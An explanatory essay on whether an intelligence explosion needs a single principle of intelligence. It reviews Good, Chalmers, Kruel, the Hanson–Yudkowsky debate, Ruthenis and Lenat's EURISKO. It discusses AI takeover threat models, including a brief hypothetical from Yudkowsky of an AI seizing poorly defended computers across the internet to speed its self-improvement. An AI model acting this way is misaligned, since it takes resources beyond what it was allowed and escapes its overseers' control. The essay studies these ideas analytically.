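# Does an intelligence explosion need a single principle of intelligence?

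## The claim and its origin

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in the ability of artificial intelligence (AI) driven by recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to make better AI systems, which then help to make still better ones. Writers disagree about whether this could happen, how fast it would go, and what it would require. Some critics say it would require a single principle of intelligence, a compact idea or algorithm that accounts for most of general intelligence and that someone could discover all at once. If they are right and no such principle exists, AI should improve as most technologies do, through many small steps in many separate fields.

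### Good's argument

The British statistician Irving John Good coined the term "intelligence explosion". Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000.

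The idea was a little older than the paper. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, Muehlhauser (2012) quotes the mathematician Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers. Muehlhauser also reports that Good described the mechanism in 1959, six years before he named it.

Good's argument does not depend on how intelligence works. He guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain a vast artificial neural network, a web of simple connected units loosely modelled on brain cells. It would learn through positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. Its designers would find the right settings, and even the right design philosophy, by successive approximation. His guess did not involve a master equation for intelligence. He declined to speculate about later machines: "who am I to guess what principles they will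 devise?"

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers put the argument into numbered premises, which makes it easier to see where it could fail. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++. Good's reasoning supports the last premise. If every system can build a successor that exceeds it by some fixed margin, a long enough chain of successors reaches AI++.

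The chain depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which is that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is false, a 10% gain in one generation might allow only a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. The machines would keep improving forever, but their total gain would approach only about 21%.

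A commenter called antigonus stated the condition more exactly in the LessWrong thread *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, where lukeprog (2011) had collected objections. Let f(x, y) be the difficulty, measured for instance in expected development time, of building a system of intelligence y for a designer of intelligence x. Hardly anyone doubts that f falls as x rises and y stays fixed, because cleverer designers find a given job easier. An explosion needs the stronger condition that f(x, x+1) falls fairly quickly as x rises, so that each designer finds the step beyond itself easier than the previous designer found its own. An AI with an IQ of 180 might build one with an IQ of 190 much sooner than people could, but still take longer than people took to build the AI with an IQ of 180. Antigonus had seen little evidence for the stronger condition and complained that writers kept confusing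 it with the weaker one.

### Kruel's challenge

In November 2011 Alexander Kruel, a blogger who posted on LessWrong as XiXiDu, collected objections from his blog in *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*. Under the heading "Artificial general intelligence, a single break-through?" he asked what evidence there was for "some principle that, once discovered, allows us to grow superhuman intelligence overnight". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle the whole range of intellectual tasks.

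Kruel suggested that there might be no single principle of intelligence, either because no discrete algorithm captures it or because it is modular, a collection of parts that each do their own job. In either case, he thought, nobody would ever suddenly build a machine that extends itself without limit. He expected long, painstaking, step-by-step work on expert systems. Strictly, an expert system is a program built from hand-written rules, but Kruel used the term for any program that performs well in one narrow field. His title includes the words "low priority" because slow development would give people time to learn from small mistakes, and other dangers would arise in the meantime.

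In this short passage, Kruel mostly asks for evidence. He gives his impression and offers no proof that a principle cannot exist. In the rest of the post, he adds that narrow programs may not combine into one coherent agent, that AIXI, a mathematical theory of intelligence, is useless in practice, and that no program had yet taught itself chess from the rules alone. He also argues that discovery owes much to luck and that minds may face a tradeoff between plasticity (the capacity to keep learning and changing) and stable goals.

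He also conflated how suddenly people arrive at AGI with how fast AGI improves afterwards, though Good had no need to connect the two. If engineers spent eighty years tuning narrow programs before one of their machines could design its own successor, Good's loop could still begin in year eighty-one and proceed quickly.

Kruel's remark about modularity points to a better version of the objection. If a general intelligence consists of a thousand parts, each tuned separately, then improving it may take a thousand separate pieces of work, and the machine would have to do that work just as its makers did. The lack of a single principle would then slow the machine's self-improvement as well as the work of building it. How much it slows self-improvement depends on how fast the machine, or many copies of it, could do the separate jobs, which is an empirical question.

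### What "single principle" could mean

People who argue about a single principle of intelligence may have any of three things in mind.

A single principle of intelligence could mean a short theory, a statement of what intelligence is that fits on a page. Such a theory can be correct but give an engineer almost no guidance. Kruel conceded that AIXI proves there is a general theory of intelligence, but he compared its distance from a working mind to the distance between a Turing machine with an infinite tape (an idealised computer that nobody can build) and a real supercomputer.

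Another reading is that a single breakthrough will bring most of the gain all at once. This is a claim about history, and it doesn't require the discovery to be short or elegant, or its finders to understand why it works. Kruel's word "overnight" fits this reading.

The remaining possibility is a single learning algorithm that gets its knowledge from data. The algorithm may fit in a few lines while the trained system is enormous, because nearly everything the system can do comes from what it has learned. Good's reinforced neural network is a machine of this type. Such a machine could be general without appearing suddenly, since it would have to be taught, and its designers might need decades of trial and error to get the settings right.

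Evidence for one of these claims can be poor evidence for another. Intelligence could lack a tidy theory and still be produced by a learning algorithm, and a learning algorithm could succeed without the next advance coming in one jump.

### Who claims what

Three questions need separate answers: whether an intelligence explosion requires a single principle of intelligence, whether such a principle exists, and whether finding it would be enough to cause an explosion.

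Kruel and the people he was criticising mostly talked past each other on this requirement, because few of those who expected an explosion had said that it needed a single principle. The *Intelligence explosion* reference page on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, defines the event by fast, consistent returns on the work a machine invests in its own cognitive powers. The standard example is a machine rewriting its own software, but seizing more computing power also counts. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of the idea, also names returns on cognitive reinvestment as the key issue. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) similarly starts from the feedback loop that arises when AI helps with AI research, and examines the conditions under which that loop could run away.

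Chalmers rebuilt the argument without assuming that intelligence is one thing. His version requires a capacity G such that a gain in G brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to create systems with more G. People must also be able to build a system that has more G than they have, and there must be a capacity H that people care about and that rises when G rises far enough. G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning. Given these assumptions, and no disaster or deliberate halt, G explodes and H rises with it. This version can hold even if the mind is modular. It depends mainly on the correlation between G and H, which Chalmers admits is far from trivial. He finds the correlation easier to believe for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy.

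The believers were less united on whether a principle exists than Kruel's question suggests. Good expected a learning machine and left the later principles open. Chalmers thought software was the biggest obstacle and wrote in 2010 that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, which seems to imply that a discovery was still needed. But he also listed direct programming, machine learning, artificial evolution and emulation (copying a brain neuron by neuron) as routes to human-level AI. Evolution produced human intelligence without anyone understanding a principle first, and emulating a brain would not require one either. Chalmers cautioned, however, that a more faithful copy of a brain is not a more intelligent one, so emulation might stall at the human level until someone found a method that could be extended.

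Good also did not say that a principle would be sufficient for an intelligence explosion. He used "unquestionably" to describe what would follow once an ultraintelligent machine existed. Kruel denied that a principle would be sufficient, arguing that even a machine with a complete theory of intelligence would need chips, factories and the cooperation of a whole economy, and would have to obtain them with the intelligence it started with.

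### The explosion as a conjunction

Kruel also made an argument about probability. Advocates often described the explosion as disjunctive, meaning that any one of several paths would lead to it. One draft paper of the time compared it to the evolution of eyes and the emergence of markets. Kruel replied in *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?*, also from November 2011, with the example of a shopping trip. Mary will buy something at the supermarket if she is hungry, is thirsty or needs a coffee machine, so a purchase looks likely. But she must also have money, she must need something, and the shop must be open. However many reasons she has for going, the purchase is at most as probable as all of these requirements being met.

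In March 2012 he applied this to the explosion itself and named five premises that would all have to hold:

1. Fast recursive self-improvement is logically possible.
2. It is physically possible.
3. It is economically feasible.
4. It is the default outcome once AGI exists.
5. People will develop AGI quickly.

Under the fifth, he repeated his question about a principle that yields superhuman intelligence overnight. The probability of the explosion is then the probability that all five are true, and he thought there were many more.

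Kruel did not assign probabilities to the five premises. If each had a 50% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five are true would be 0.5⁵, or about 3%. At 90% each, it would still be only 59%.

The weak point is that multiplying the probabilities of Kruel's premises assumes they are independent, which his formula, a joint probability, does not. The premises are clearly correlated. Whatever is economically feasible is physically possible, and whatever is physically possible is logically possible, so a 50% probability of feasibility already accounts for the first two premises. That leaves three factors of one half, which give 12.5%. Good's loop does not need the fifth premise, as the eighty-year example shows. Dropping it raises the figure to 25%, eight times the original, without any new evidence about AI.

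The correct method is to multiply conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of each step given that the earlier steps have happened. The physicist Michael Nielsen did this with three steps in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* The first is that computers reach human intelligence within 100 years. The second is that, if so, they rapidly and repeatedly raise their own intelligence, and the third is that, if both happen, the world changes beyond recognition. He thought a reasonable person could put the first two anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9 and the last from 0.2 to 0.9, so the product runs from 0.2% to just over 70%. The width of that range mostly reflects how little anyone knew, but Nielsen's conclusion that a figure near zero requires a strong and specific reason seems right.

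One of Nielsen's readers wanted to insert a further step, that the new intelligences would care about the physical world at all. Nielsen replied that this changes nothing, because the probabilities of the two resulting steps must multiply to the probability of the original one. The reader answered that if people assign each step a "reasonable" range of 0.2 to 0.9 simply because it is a step, then splitting one step in two lowers its range to between 0.04 and 0.81, so the answer depends on how many steps they use. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had made the same point in a remark that Kruel himself quoted, that any prediction can be rephrased as the product of indefinitely many conditions. A commenter on Kruel's post added that a writer can phrase any such claim with either "and" or "or".

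One reply is that many paths could lead to AGI. If three independent routes each have a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Kruel's supermarket example shows the limit of this reply. If all the routes also need some common condition that has a probability of 30%, the total falls to about 15%. Having more routes makes AGI more likely, but it doesn't make a shared requirement more likely to be met. For an intelligence explosion, the obvious shared requirement is strong enough feedback, the condition that Chalmers and antigonus isolated. Kruel needed to show that every route depends on a single principle of intelligence, because only then would that principle be another shared requirement.

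### Fermat's Last Theorem

Kruel used Fermat's Last Theorem to illustrate how hard a simply stated problem can be. According to the theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. The proof took more than 350 years to find and ran to over a hundred pages. Kruel implied that if a one-line statement could be this hard to prove, nobody should expect an AI to make itself clever enough to prove such theorems, let alone ones beyond all human reach.

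In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to its *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, dozens of agents running one of its Claude models wrote the proof in 11 days, largely on their own. Mathematicians had expected the job to take years. The proof contains 29,500 intermediate theorems and fills 13 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. Two months later, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) described how 1,000 agents running a newer model had reproduced the result. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that a formalisation of the proof took 30 hours.

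The agents followed a simplified version of the proof that Andrew Wiles published in 1995, and only the checking was new. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician leading the human effort to do the same work, told The Next Web, in *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about formalisation. The result alone therefore does not meet Kruel's challenge, which was about finding proofs. Anthropic itself contrasts it with AI-driven work on another famous problem, the Riemann hypothesis, which did produce new mathematics. Together, the two cases make Fermat's theorem a weak example of what machines cannot do.

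They are weaker evidence about self-improvement, since proving a theorem is not the same as building a better prover. But the model was a general-purpose one, not a theorem-proving program refined over decades, which bears on the future that Kruel expected. Its agents failed at first, losing track of the state of the project and no longer working together effectively. They succeeded only after Anthropic moved them to a platform, designed by a Columbia University group, that mapped which theorems depended on which.

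## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate on large and small insights

In late 2008, three years before Kruel asked for evidence of a single principle, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a series of blog posts over a closely related question, whether progress in AI comes from a few large insights or from thousands of small ones. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, the transcript of a live debate from 2011, and some later essays. "Foom" is their word for an AI becoming far smarter than anything else around within weeks or hours, and then being able to produce advances that would take people decades.

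Hanson agreed that machines would speed up growth. In the 1990s he had predicted that an economy run by machine intelligence would double in size in between a month and a year. But he rejected the local version of the explosion, in which one small team's AI outgrows the rest of the world combined. Yudkowsky remarked that most critics objected to the word "fast", while Hanson objected to "local". Their argument about insights was largely about whether one project could ever have enough of them.

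### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool Corp, which believes it has found an unusually good set of tools for improving one another. If tool A helps to improve B, B helps to improve C, and C helps to improve A, the whole set improves together, fastest when the circle is short and each link is strong. UberTool plans to put its tools through repeated rounds of this improvement and keep the results to itself until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. He wrote that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

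He then offered a real candidate. In 1962 the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart saw that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and he foresaw in detail what those tools would look like. He led a skilled team that pursued the plan for years. In 1968 the team gave a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the first public showing of the mouse, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its tools do not seem to have made it radically productive, even at the job of improving tools. (Engelbart himself never suggested that it might take over the world.)

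Hanson doubted that Engelbart had missed some key idea. He thought that even a look at modern software would not have helped Engelbart much, because most tools need both a few key insights and "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate among a large community of tool builders and users. Engelbart's failure is weak evidence for this, since it is a single case and his money ran out, but Hanson also could not recall any small team that had gained sudden power by the UberTool route.

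In 2010 Hanson made the same point with cities. He roughly estimated that the land and buildings around New York were worth over 30% of all real estate in the developed world in 2002, and said nobody understands at a deep level why the city works so well. He imagined geniuses discovering a grand theory of cities, building the perfect one and using the profits to conquer everyone else. Nobody fears this, he wrote, because cities work well by getting many details right. He thought minds were similar, with parts that depend on each other so intricately that nobody ever knows enough to redesign the whole at once.

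Hanson accepted that large insights exist. Yudkowsky had defined an insight as a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, and gave calculus as an example. Hanson guessed in a comment that insights follow something like a power law, with many of small scope and a few of large scope. That guess is compatible with either man's view, because Hanson did not give an exponent. Suppose the number of insights larger than size s is proportional to 1/sᵃ. If a is 1.16, the largest 1% of insights account for about half of the total gain, and progress is lumpy. If a is 3, they account for less than 5%.

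His confidence came partly from nine years of working in AI, until the mid-1990s. He later wrote that he had never seen one reasonable architecture (a system's overall design) do hugely better than another, and that getting lots of details right mattered far more. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduces a passage in which Hanson lists fifteen arguments against a local explosion. Several support the same view. Hanson argues that architecture had mattered only modestly in sixty years of research, that new architectural proposals were becoming rarer, and that better algorithms seemed to follow better hardware. A reader complained that the works Hanson cites support his claims much less strongly than his flat assertions suggest, and Muehlhauser agreed.

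The point about hardware also weakens the evidence from Hanson's own career. A design that works well only with a lot of computing power will look no better than its rivals until someone has that much power, and researchers in the early 1990s did not.

### Why Engelbart's loop was too weak

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have taken over the world, but for a different reason. He borrowed k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a reactor produces. He used it loosely for the amount of further improvement that each improvement brings.

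Yudkowsky's example of a low k was an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs so that they run faster. When programmers run such a compiler on itself, they get a faster compiler that is no better at finding improvements. Suppose, generously, that the extra speed lets it find a few more. In his illustration, the first pass makes the compiler 20% faster, the second brings the total to 24% and the third to 24.8%. Each gain is a fifth of the one before, so k is 0.2 and the total never exceeds 0.2/(1 − 0.2), or 25%. With a k of 0.9, the same first step would eventually triple the compiler's speed, and with a k of 1 or more, the speed would grow without limit.

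Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's k was low because computers helped with little of the real work. A word processor makes it easier to cut and paste, but the hard part of writing is coming up with good sentences and arguments, which the brain does by processes nobody can observe or edit. If Engelbart overestimated the typewriter's share of the labour by a factor of ten, an expected gain of 20% becomes 2%. His team also took most of its technology from the outside world. If a group creates only 1% of the progress it uses, raising its own productivity by 50% speeds up its technology by only 0.5%. Yudkowsky wrote that the outcome would have been different if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by one point.

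Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really thought modern computers made office workers only 10% more productive than they were in 1950. Yudkowsky answered that only reinvestable gains count, meaning those that help people make the next round of tools. Hanson also asked why only changes to the mind's own architecture should be called "recursive", when many earlier innovations had also given people new things to improve. Later writers have used the word in Hanson's broader sense. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies "recursive self-improvement" even when people still do almost all the work. Engelbart's laboratory qualifies by that standard, though its k was far below 1.

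Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less here than they seemed to, since both thought that a small team must import most of its progress from a large community. Yudkowsky added that a tool that was itself a mind could take over more and more of the community's intellectual labour, including the small insights. Hanson's argument is therefore stronger against a single team with a clever idea, and much weaker against AI systems that can do the work of thousands of researchers.

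### Folding optimisation back on itself

Yudkowsky expected AI to differ from every earlier tool because it could work on the algorithms it thinks with. He sorted the causes behind any solved problem into levels. The lowest level is the task itself, such as building a bridge. The next two are knowledge, such as how gravity works, and knowledge about how to find knowledge, such as the scientific method. The fourth is the algorithms that the brain runs, and the highest is whatever built the brain, which for people is natural selection. People have greatly improved the lower levels while their brains stayed roughly the same.

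Suppose someone asks an AI to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. If the AI's own memory uses the old algorithm, it can install the new one in itself, so an ordinary programming task at the lowest level has changed the highest level. Yudkowsky called this folding the process back on itself and compared it to reinvesting the interest on a bond. An investor who spends the interest each year receives a total of y = m·t after t years. If she buys more bonds with it instead, her income depends on what she already has, so dy/dt = m·y and her wealth grows exponentially, as eᵐᵗ.

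Yudkowsky did not think equations this simple could describe a self-improving AI, and he drew only the qualitative conclusion that a process that improves itself should either run out of improvements almost immediately or explode. Growth slow enough for people to follow would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns, a narrow target he called the soft-takeoff keyhole.

The bond example does not show that feedback must either stall or explode. One reader of Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) pointed out that dy/dt = m·y gives smooth growth for any value of m, with no threshold separating slow growth from fast. Weaker feedback, such as dy/dt = m·√y, also gives steady growth, with y rising as the square of time.

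Another reader, Phil, objected that Yudkowsky had declared the course of a takeoff impossible to calculate, so he could not rule out one that lasted six months. Yudkowsky replied that we can estimate how small a target the Earth is without predicting exactly where an asteroid will go. Similarly, he argued, human timescales cover a small part of the range of possible speeds, so an AI's speed will probably fall outside that part. This argument assumes that the AI's speed has nothing to do with ours. But, as a commenter replied, people would do all of the early work, and the AI would depend on the human economy for some time afterwards.

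A commenter called luzr doubted that an AI could usefully rewrite itself. Its code might be short and already well optimised, and its mind might consist of a vast number of learned connections that it could understand no better than people understand their own brains. Today's neural networks fit this description well. Luzr accepted that such an AI might still build a better successor, which is all that Good's argument requires.

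### An explosion without a simple principle

None of this requires intelligence to be simple. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) had already called intelligence "the complex expression of a complex set of principles". He described the mind as a system of specialised parts that depend on each other as the body depends on the heart, so that removing one leaves something that does not work at all. He blamed much of AI's history of failure on "physics envy", the hope that one discovery would explain all of intelligence, as a single equation can explain many physical phenomena. Someone who knows that bicycles consist of atoms still does not know how to build a bicycle. He was still citing the paper in the 2008 debate.

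The same paper treats recursive self-improvement as one of the main advantages AI could have over evolved minds. The brain had to evolve in stages, each useful at the time, but an AI with even a little general intelligence can help build the rest of itself. A designer can also change several interdependent parts together, which evolution cannot do. This partly answers Hanson's argument about cities, because someone who understands how the parts fit together may be able to improve them despite their interdependence. Hanson thought nobody would ever understand enough to do this, and neither he nor Yudkowsky had a way to measure how much an AI could learn about its own design.

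Yudkowsky also distinguished insights from feedback. Newton's calculus made a huge range of problems easier, but nobody could repeat the same step to get a calculus twice as powerful. If a principle of intelligence is an insight of this kind, finding it would bring one large gain, and an explosion would still need a feedback loop. He also listed possible jumps in capability that require no discovery about intelligence. In *Hard Takeoff* he imagined an AI that needs fifty years to make the changes it has planned and then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet. Ten thousand times the computing power might make it only ten times faster, but every later improvement would also run on the added computers.

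In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky makes the most general version of the argument by comparing three situations. If k is well below 1, each further gain takes exponentially more effort. Engineers could build machines as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but the machines would achieve little because the easy discoveries have already been made. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy, a view he roughly attributes to Hanson. If k is far above 1, an intelligence explosion occurs. These situations differ in the return on effort, and any of them could occur whether intelligence is simple or complicated.

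Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. When k was 1.0006, the pile's output doubled every two minutes. When k was slightly below 1, output levelled off each time. Fermi had calculated that k would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium. The example shows that accumulation can produce a sharp threshold, since nobody had to discover a new principle to add layer 57, though Yudkowsky warns that it is not an argument about AI. AI could similarly improve through thousands of small insights until one of them, no more remarkable than the others, raised k above 1.

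Yudkowsky did expect a few of the insights to be large. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review on the website LessWrong, he guessed in 2011 that about ten insights separated the AI of the day from superhuman AI, and said that one or two might be the important ones. This is a claim about how many discoveries remained. As the reviewer observed, a rocket may depend on a few basic insights and still be a very complicated machine.

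### Ruthenis's case for a single principle

Some people who share Yudkowsky's view of the danger do believe in a single principle. Thane Ruthenis defends one in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023). He argues that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, and that AI will become far more capable once it gains general intelligence.

He begins with two analogies. The first, Turing-completeness, shows that some abilities are all-or-nothing. A system for manipulating data is Turing-complete if it can carry out any possible computation, given enough time and memory, and a system that falls just short lacks this ability. The second, probability theory, shows that some abilities can take only one form. A few reasonable requirements for reasoning under uncertainty lead to a unique set of rules, and anyone who departs from them will reason badly.

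Ruthenis thinks a general intelligence can model any mathematical object and can treat a complicated thing as a simpler one. People can do the first, with pen and paper if necessary, and they do the second when they think of a mass of traders as a market. He argues that every agent needs such simplifications because its world is too large to fit inside its mind. It cannot know in advance what the next simplification will look like, so it has to be able to model anything. He concludes that any generally capable mind must be general in exactly the way human minds are.

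The analogies don't fully support Ruthenis's conclusion. Turing machines, ordinary programming languages and some simple grids of cells that change by fixed rules are all Turing-complete, though they work in completely different ways, so many mechanisms can produce the same all-or-nothing property. Such a property also doesn't necessarily bring a leap in practical ability, since an old home computer with enough extra memory can compute anything a supercomputer can, only far more slowly. Probability theory does single out one ideal, but the exact calculations are impractical for most real problems, so real reasoners have to approximate, and they can do so in many ways. The claim about agents is also doubtful, since a rat gets by in a world much larger than its brain without being able to model arbitrary mathematics. Ruthenis could reply that a rat is not generally capable, but that would make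 his conclusion nearly true by definition.

Language models are the obvious test. Ruthenis believed that the models of 2023 lacked the core of general intelligence and would not gain it by growing larger. If someone tells a model that a nonsense word stands for −1 and asks it to add 3 to that word, it correctly answers 2. He suggests that the model is filling in the blanks of a solution it already has, and that everything else it does is a more abstract version of this. On this view, the model has a fixed stock of abstractions and cannot form new ones.

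But he concedes that such a system would be very hard to tell from a weak general intelligence, which makes the theory difficult to refute. The new mathematics from AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis is hard to explain as filling in blanks. A defender could say that AI had become generally intelligent by then, but he would have to show that how the systems work had changed sharply.

Even if Ruthenis is right about the principle, the principle alone would not produce an explosion. He notes that people remained hunter-gatherers for thousands of years after their brains reached modern size. A newly formed core might have little computing power, and the rest of the system might seldom use the core. He expects a sudden leap mainly because he thinks developers already train their models with far more computing power than a minimal general intelligence needs. The first system to acquire the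 core would then be strongly superhuman. This assumption about spare computing power could be false even if the principle exists.

### Scoring the debate

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* collects predictions from the book that could be tested over the following fifteen years. For each one, it assesses whose followers would have been more surprised by events. Each prediction in the table is worded so that Yudkowsky agrees with it and Hanson disagrees.

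| Prediction | Reviewer's verdict | A reply in the comments |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-coding knowledge, as in the Cyc project, is not a promising route to AI | Yudkowsky was right | Cyc was only slow to pay off |
| AI will come before computer emulations of brains | Yudkowsky, by a little | There is no evidence yet either way |
| AIs will not easily share what they have learned | Hanson was right | Developers still train most new language models from scratch |
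| Improvements to one AI will not help others much | Hanson was right | New designs spread, but changes to one network's learned connections do not |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson was right | Researchers' time held progress back more than hardware did |
| The right architecture matters more than accumulated human knowledge | Unclear | Hanson was right, because the leading models imitate people |
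| A few large insights will take AI past the human level | Depends on the reading | The key ideas behind language models were simple |

The reviewer concluded that Hanson had done a little better overall. This result depends heavily on which statements count as predictions, and the reviewer admitted skimming parts of the book. One commenter thought most of the questions were still open and saw only two clear results, that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner and with very general architectures, and that Hanson was right about the importance of computing power, huge investment and large projects that sell their products to the world.

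The dispute about computing power is the one most directly relevant to insights. One commenter compared the gains from algorithms and from computing power between 2012 and 2020. Better algorithms cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability on a standard image-recognition benchmark by a factor of 44. The computing power that developers used in a training run rose more than 10,000-fold. The gain was therefore about 1.6 orders of magnitude for algorithms and more than 4 for computing power. Another commenter objected that the 44-fold figure comes from one narrow task and is weak evidence about algorithms in general.

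A third argued, as a thought experiment, that researchers in 2008 would have got further with the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, than with a shipment of modern chips alone. The reviewer replied that the 2012 network that set off the deep learning boom used existing methods, and that its makers' main advance was to run it on graphics chips, which let them make it much bigger.

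The reviewer leaned towards Hanson on the number of insights. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said that the language model GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through a hundred little things. A commenter answered that the first system to reach a new level often contains many clumsy fixes that later developers remove, and expected someone to match GPT-4 within two or three years with very simple code and at most two ideas that GPT-3 lacked. Both descriptions could be accurate, because developers may need hundreds of small steps to find a design that turns out to be short once people understand it.

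The kind of principle that has done best since 2008 is a single learning algorithm that gets its knowledge from data, and neither debater predicted how far such a simple design would go. Some commenters thought Hanson's view implied that deep learning could not work, since he expected general ability to require a great deal of engineering for separate skills. Yudkowsky later said that he had argued the opposite in the debate, and that GPT-3 was simpler and more general than even he had expected. The reviewer searched the book and could not find a clear statement of that prediction. In 2002 Yudkowsky had written that neural networks could be trained on many kinds of problem but were "not generally intelligent", and he listed them among the standalone methods that could not substitute for a whole mind.

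## Two hand-built systems: Cyc and EURISKO

Hanson's thousands of small insights and Kruel's painstaking work on expert systems both suggest that people could build intelligence piece by piece. The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat spent most of his career trying to do this. His program EURISKO, which he conceived in 1976, revised its own rules. He then worked on Cyc from 1984 until his death in 2023. Its core is a huge stock of common-sense knowledge entered by hand. Lenat came to believe that there was no elegant theory of intelligence, so his two systems are a fair test of building intelligence without one.

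### How EURISKO worked

EURISKO grew out of AM (Automated Mathematician), a program that Lenat wrote for his doctorate. AM began with some basic ideas about sets, plus 243 heuristics (rules of thumb) for inventing mathematical concepts and judging which ones were interesting. It rediscovered arithmetic and then ran out of interesting things to do. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown attributed this to AM's inability to find new heuristics for the fields it had opened up. Lenat estimated that each discovery drew on about two dozen heuristics, and that each heuristic contributed to about two dozen discoveries. The number of discoveries was therefore roughly equal to the number of heuristics, so a fixed set of heuristics limited how many discoveries AM could make.

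The obvious remedy was a program that could also invent heuristics. Lenat (1983) describes such a program, EURISKO, which stored everything it worked with, from space weapons to heuristics, as records with labelled slots. Because heuristics were records too, a heuristic could examine, copy and change other heuristics or itself. EURISKO repeatedly chose a topic, then a promising task within it, then the heuristics that might help. Afterwards it logged the time taken and the results.

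EURISKO made these choices using scores from 0 to 1,000, called Worth. In a war game, for example, energy guns started with a Worth of 500. Their score fell to 100 after simulated battles showed that ships could carry enough armour to make them useless.

In one episode, EURISKO used one heuristic to change another. The first recommended generalising any operation that had succeeded many times. Heuristics count as operations, so it applied to a successful heuristic called H12. EURISKO made a looser version of H12 by changing an "and" in its first condition to "or". The new version passed that check much more often but was useful no more often, so the program deleted it. EURISKO then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, such as one against replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. Most of these rules would be too sweeping. The program's only allowance for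 this was to give each one a limited chance of taking effect and keep records, and two survived.

Lenat took about six years to get this to work at all. At first each heuristic had one large block of code for its conditions and another for its actions, and almost any change to a block produced nonsense. Lenat gradually split the blocks among dozens of specialised slots, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. A small piece with a known purpose is much easier to change sensibly. He concluded that representing knowledge in a suitable way mattered even more than discovering new heuristics.

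### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO's best-known success came in Traveller, a science-fiction war game. In its national fleet tournament, each player had a trillion credits to spend on up to 100 warships, under more than a hundred pages of rules. A ship had about 50 features with roughly ten options each, so there were about 10⁵⁰ possible ships, far too many to check one by one. Lenat added 146 concepts from the game to EURISKO by hand and gave it a conventional fleet of 20 large ships. The program changed the fleet, simulated battles that took between 2 and 30 minutes each, and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. This took about 1,300 hours of computing.

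One resulting rule was to choose a nearly extreme solution, but not the most extreme one. The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and full of small missiles. Nearly all its rivals had about 20 big ships, close to what the game's designers had calculated to be best. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire left EURISKO with 81 ships and the enemy with 15. After four exchanges, EURISKO had 46 ships and the enemy had one. Nobody connected with the program had played the game before, but it won the 1981 tournament, and most opponents resigned within minutes. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a very different fleet.

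Lenat credited himself with about 60% of the win and EURISKO with about 40%, and wrote that neither could have won alone. After every 12 hours or so of machine time, he went through the program's output, removed heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. A commenter in *Replicating Douglas Lenat’s Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* suspects that 40% is too generous to EURISKO, because Lenat was promoting his software, and regards the program as a tool for tedious simulations. Lenat did not publish the code in his lifetime, so other researchers could not check the split.

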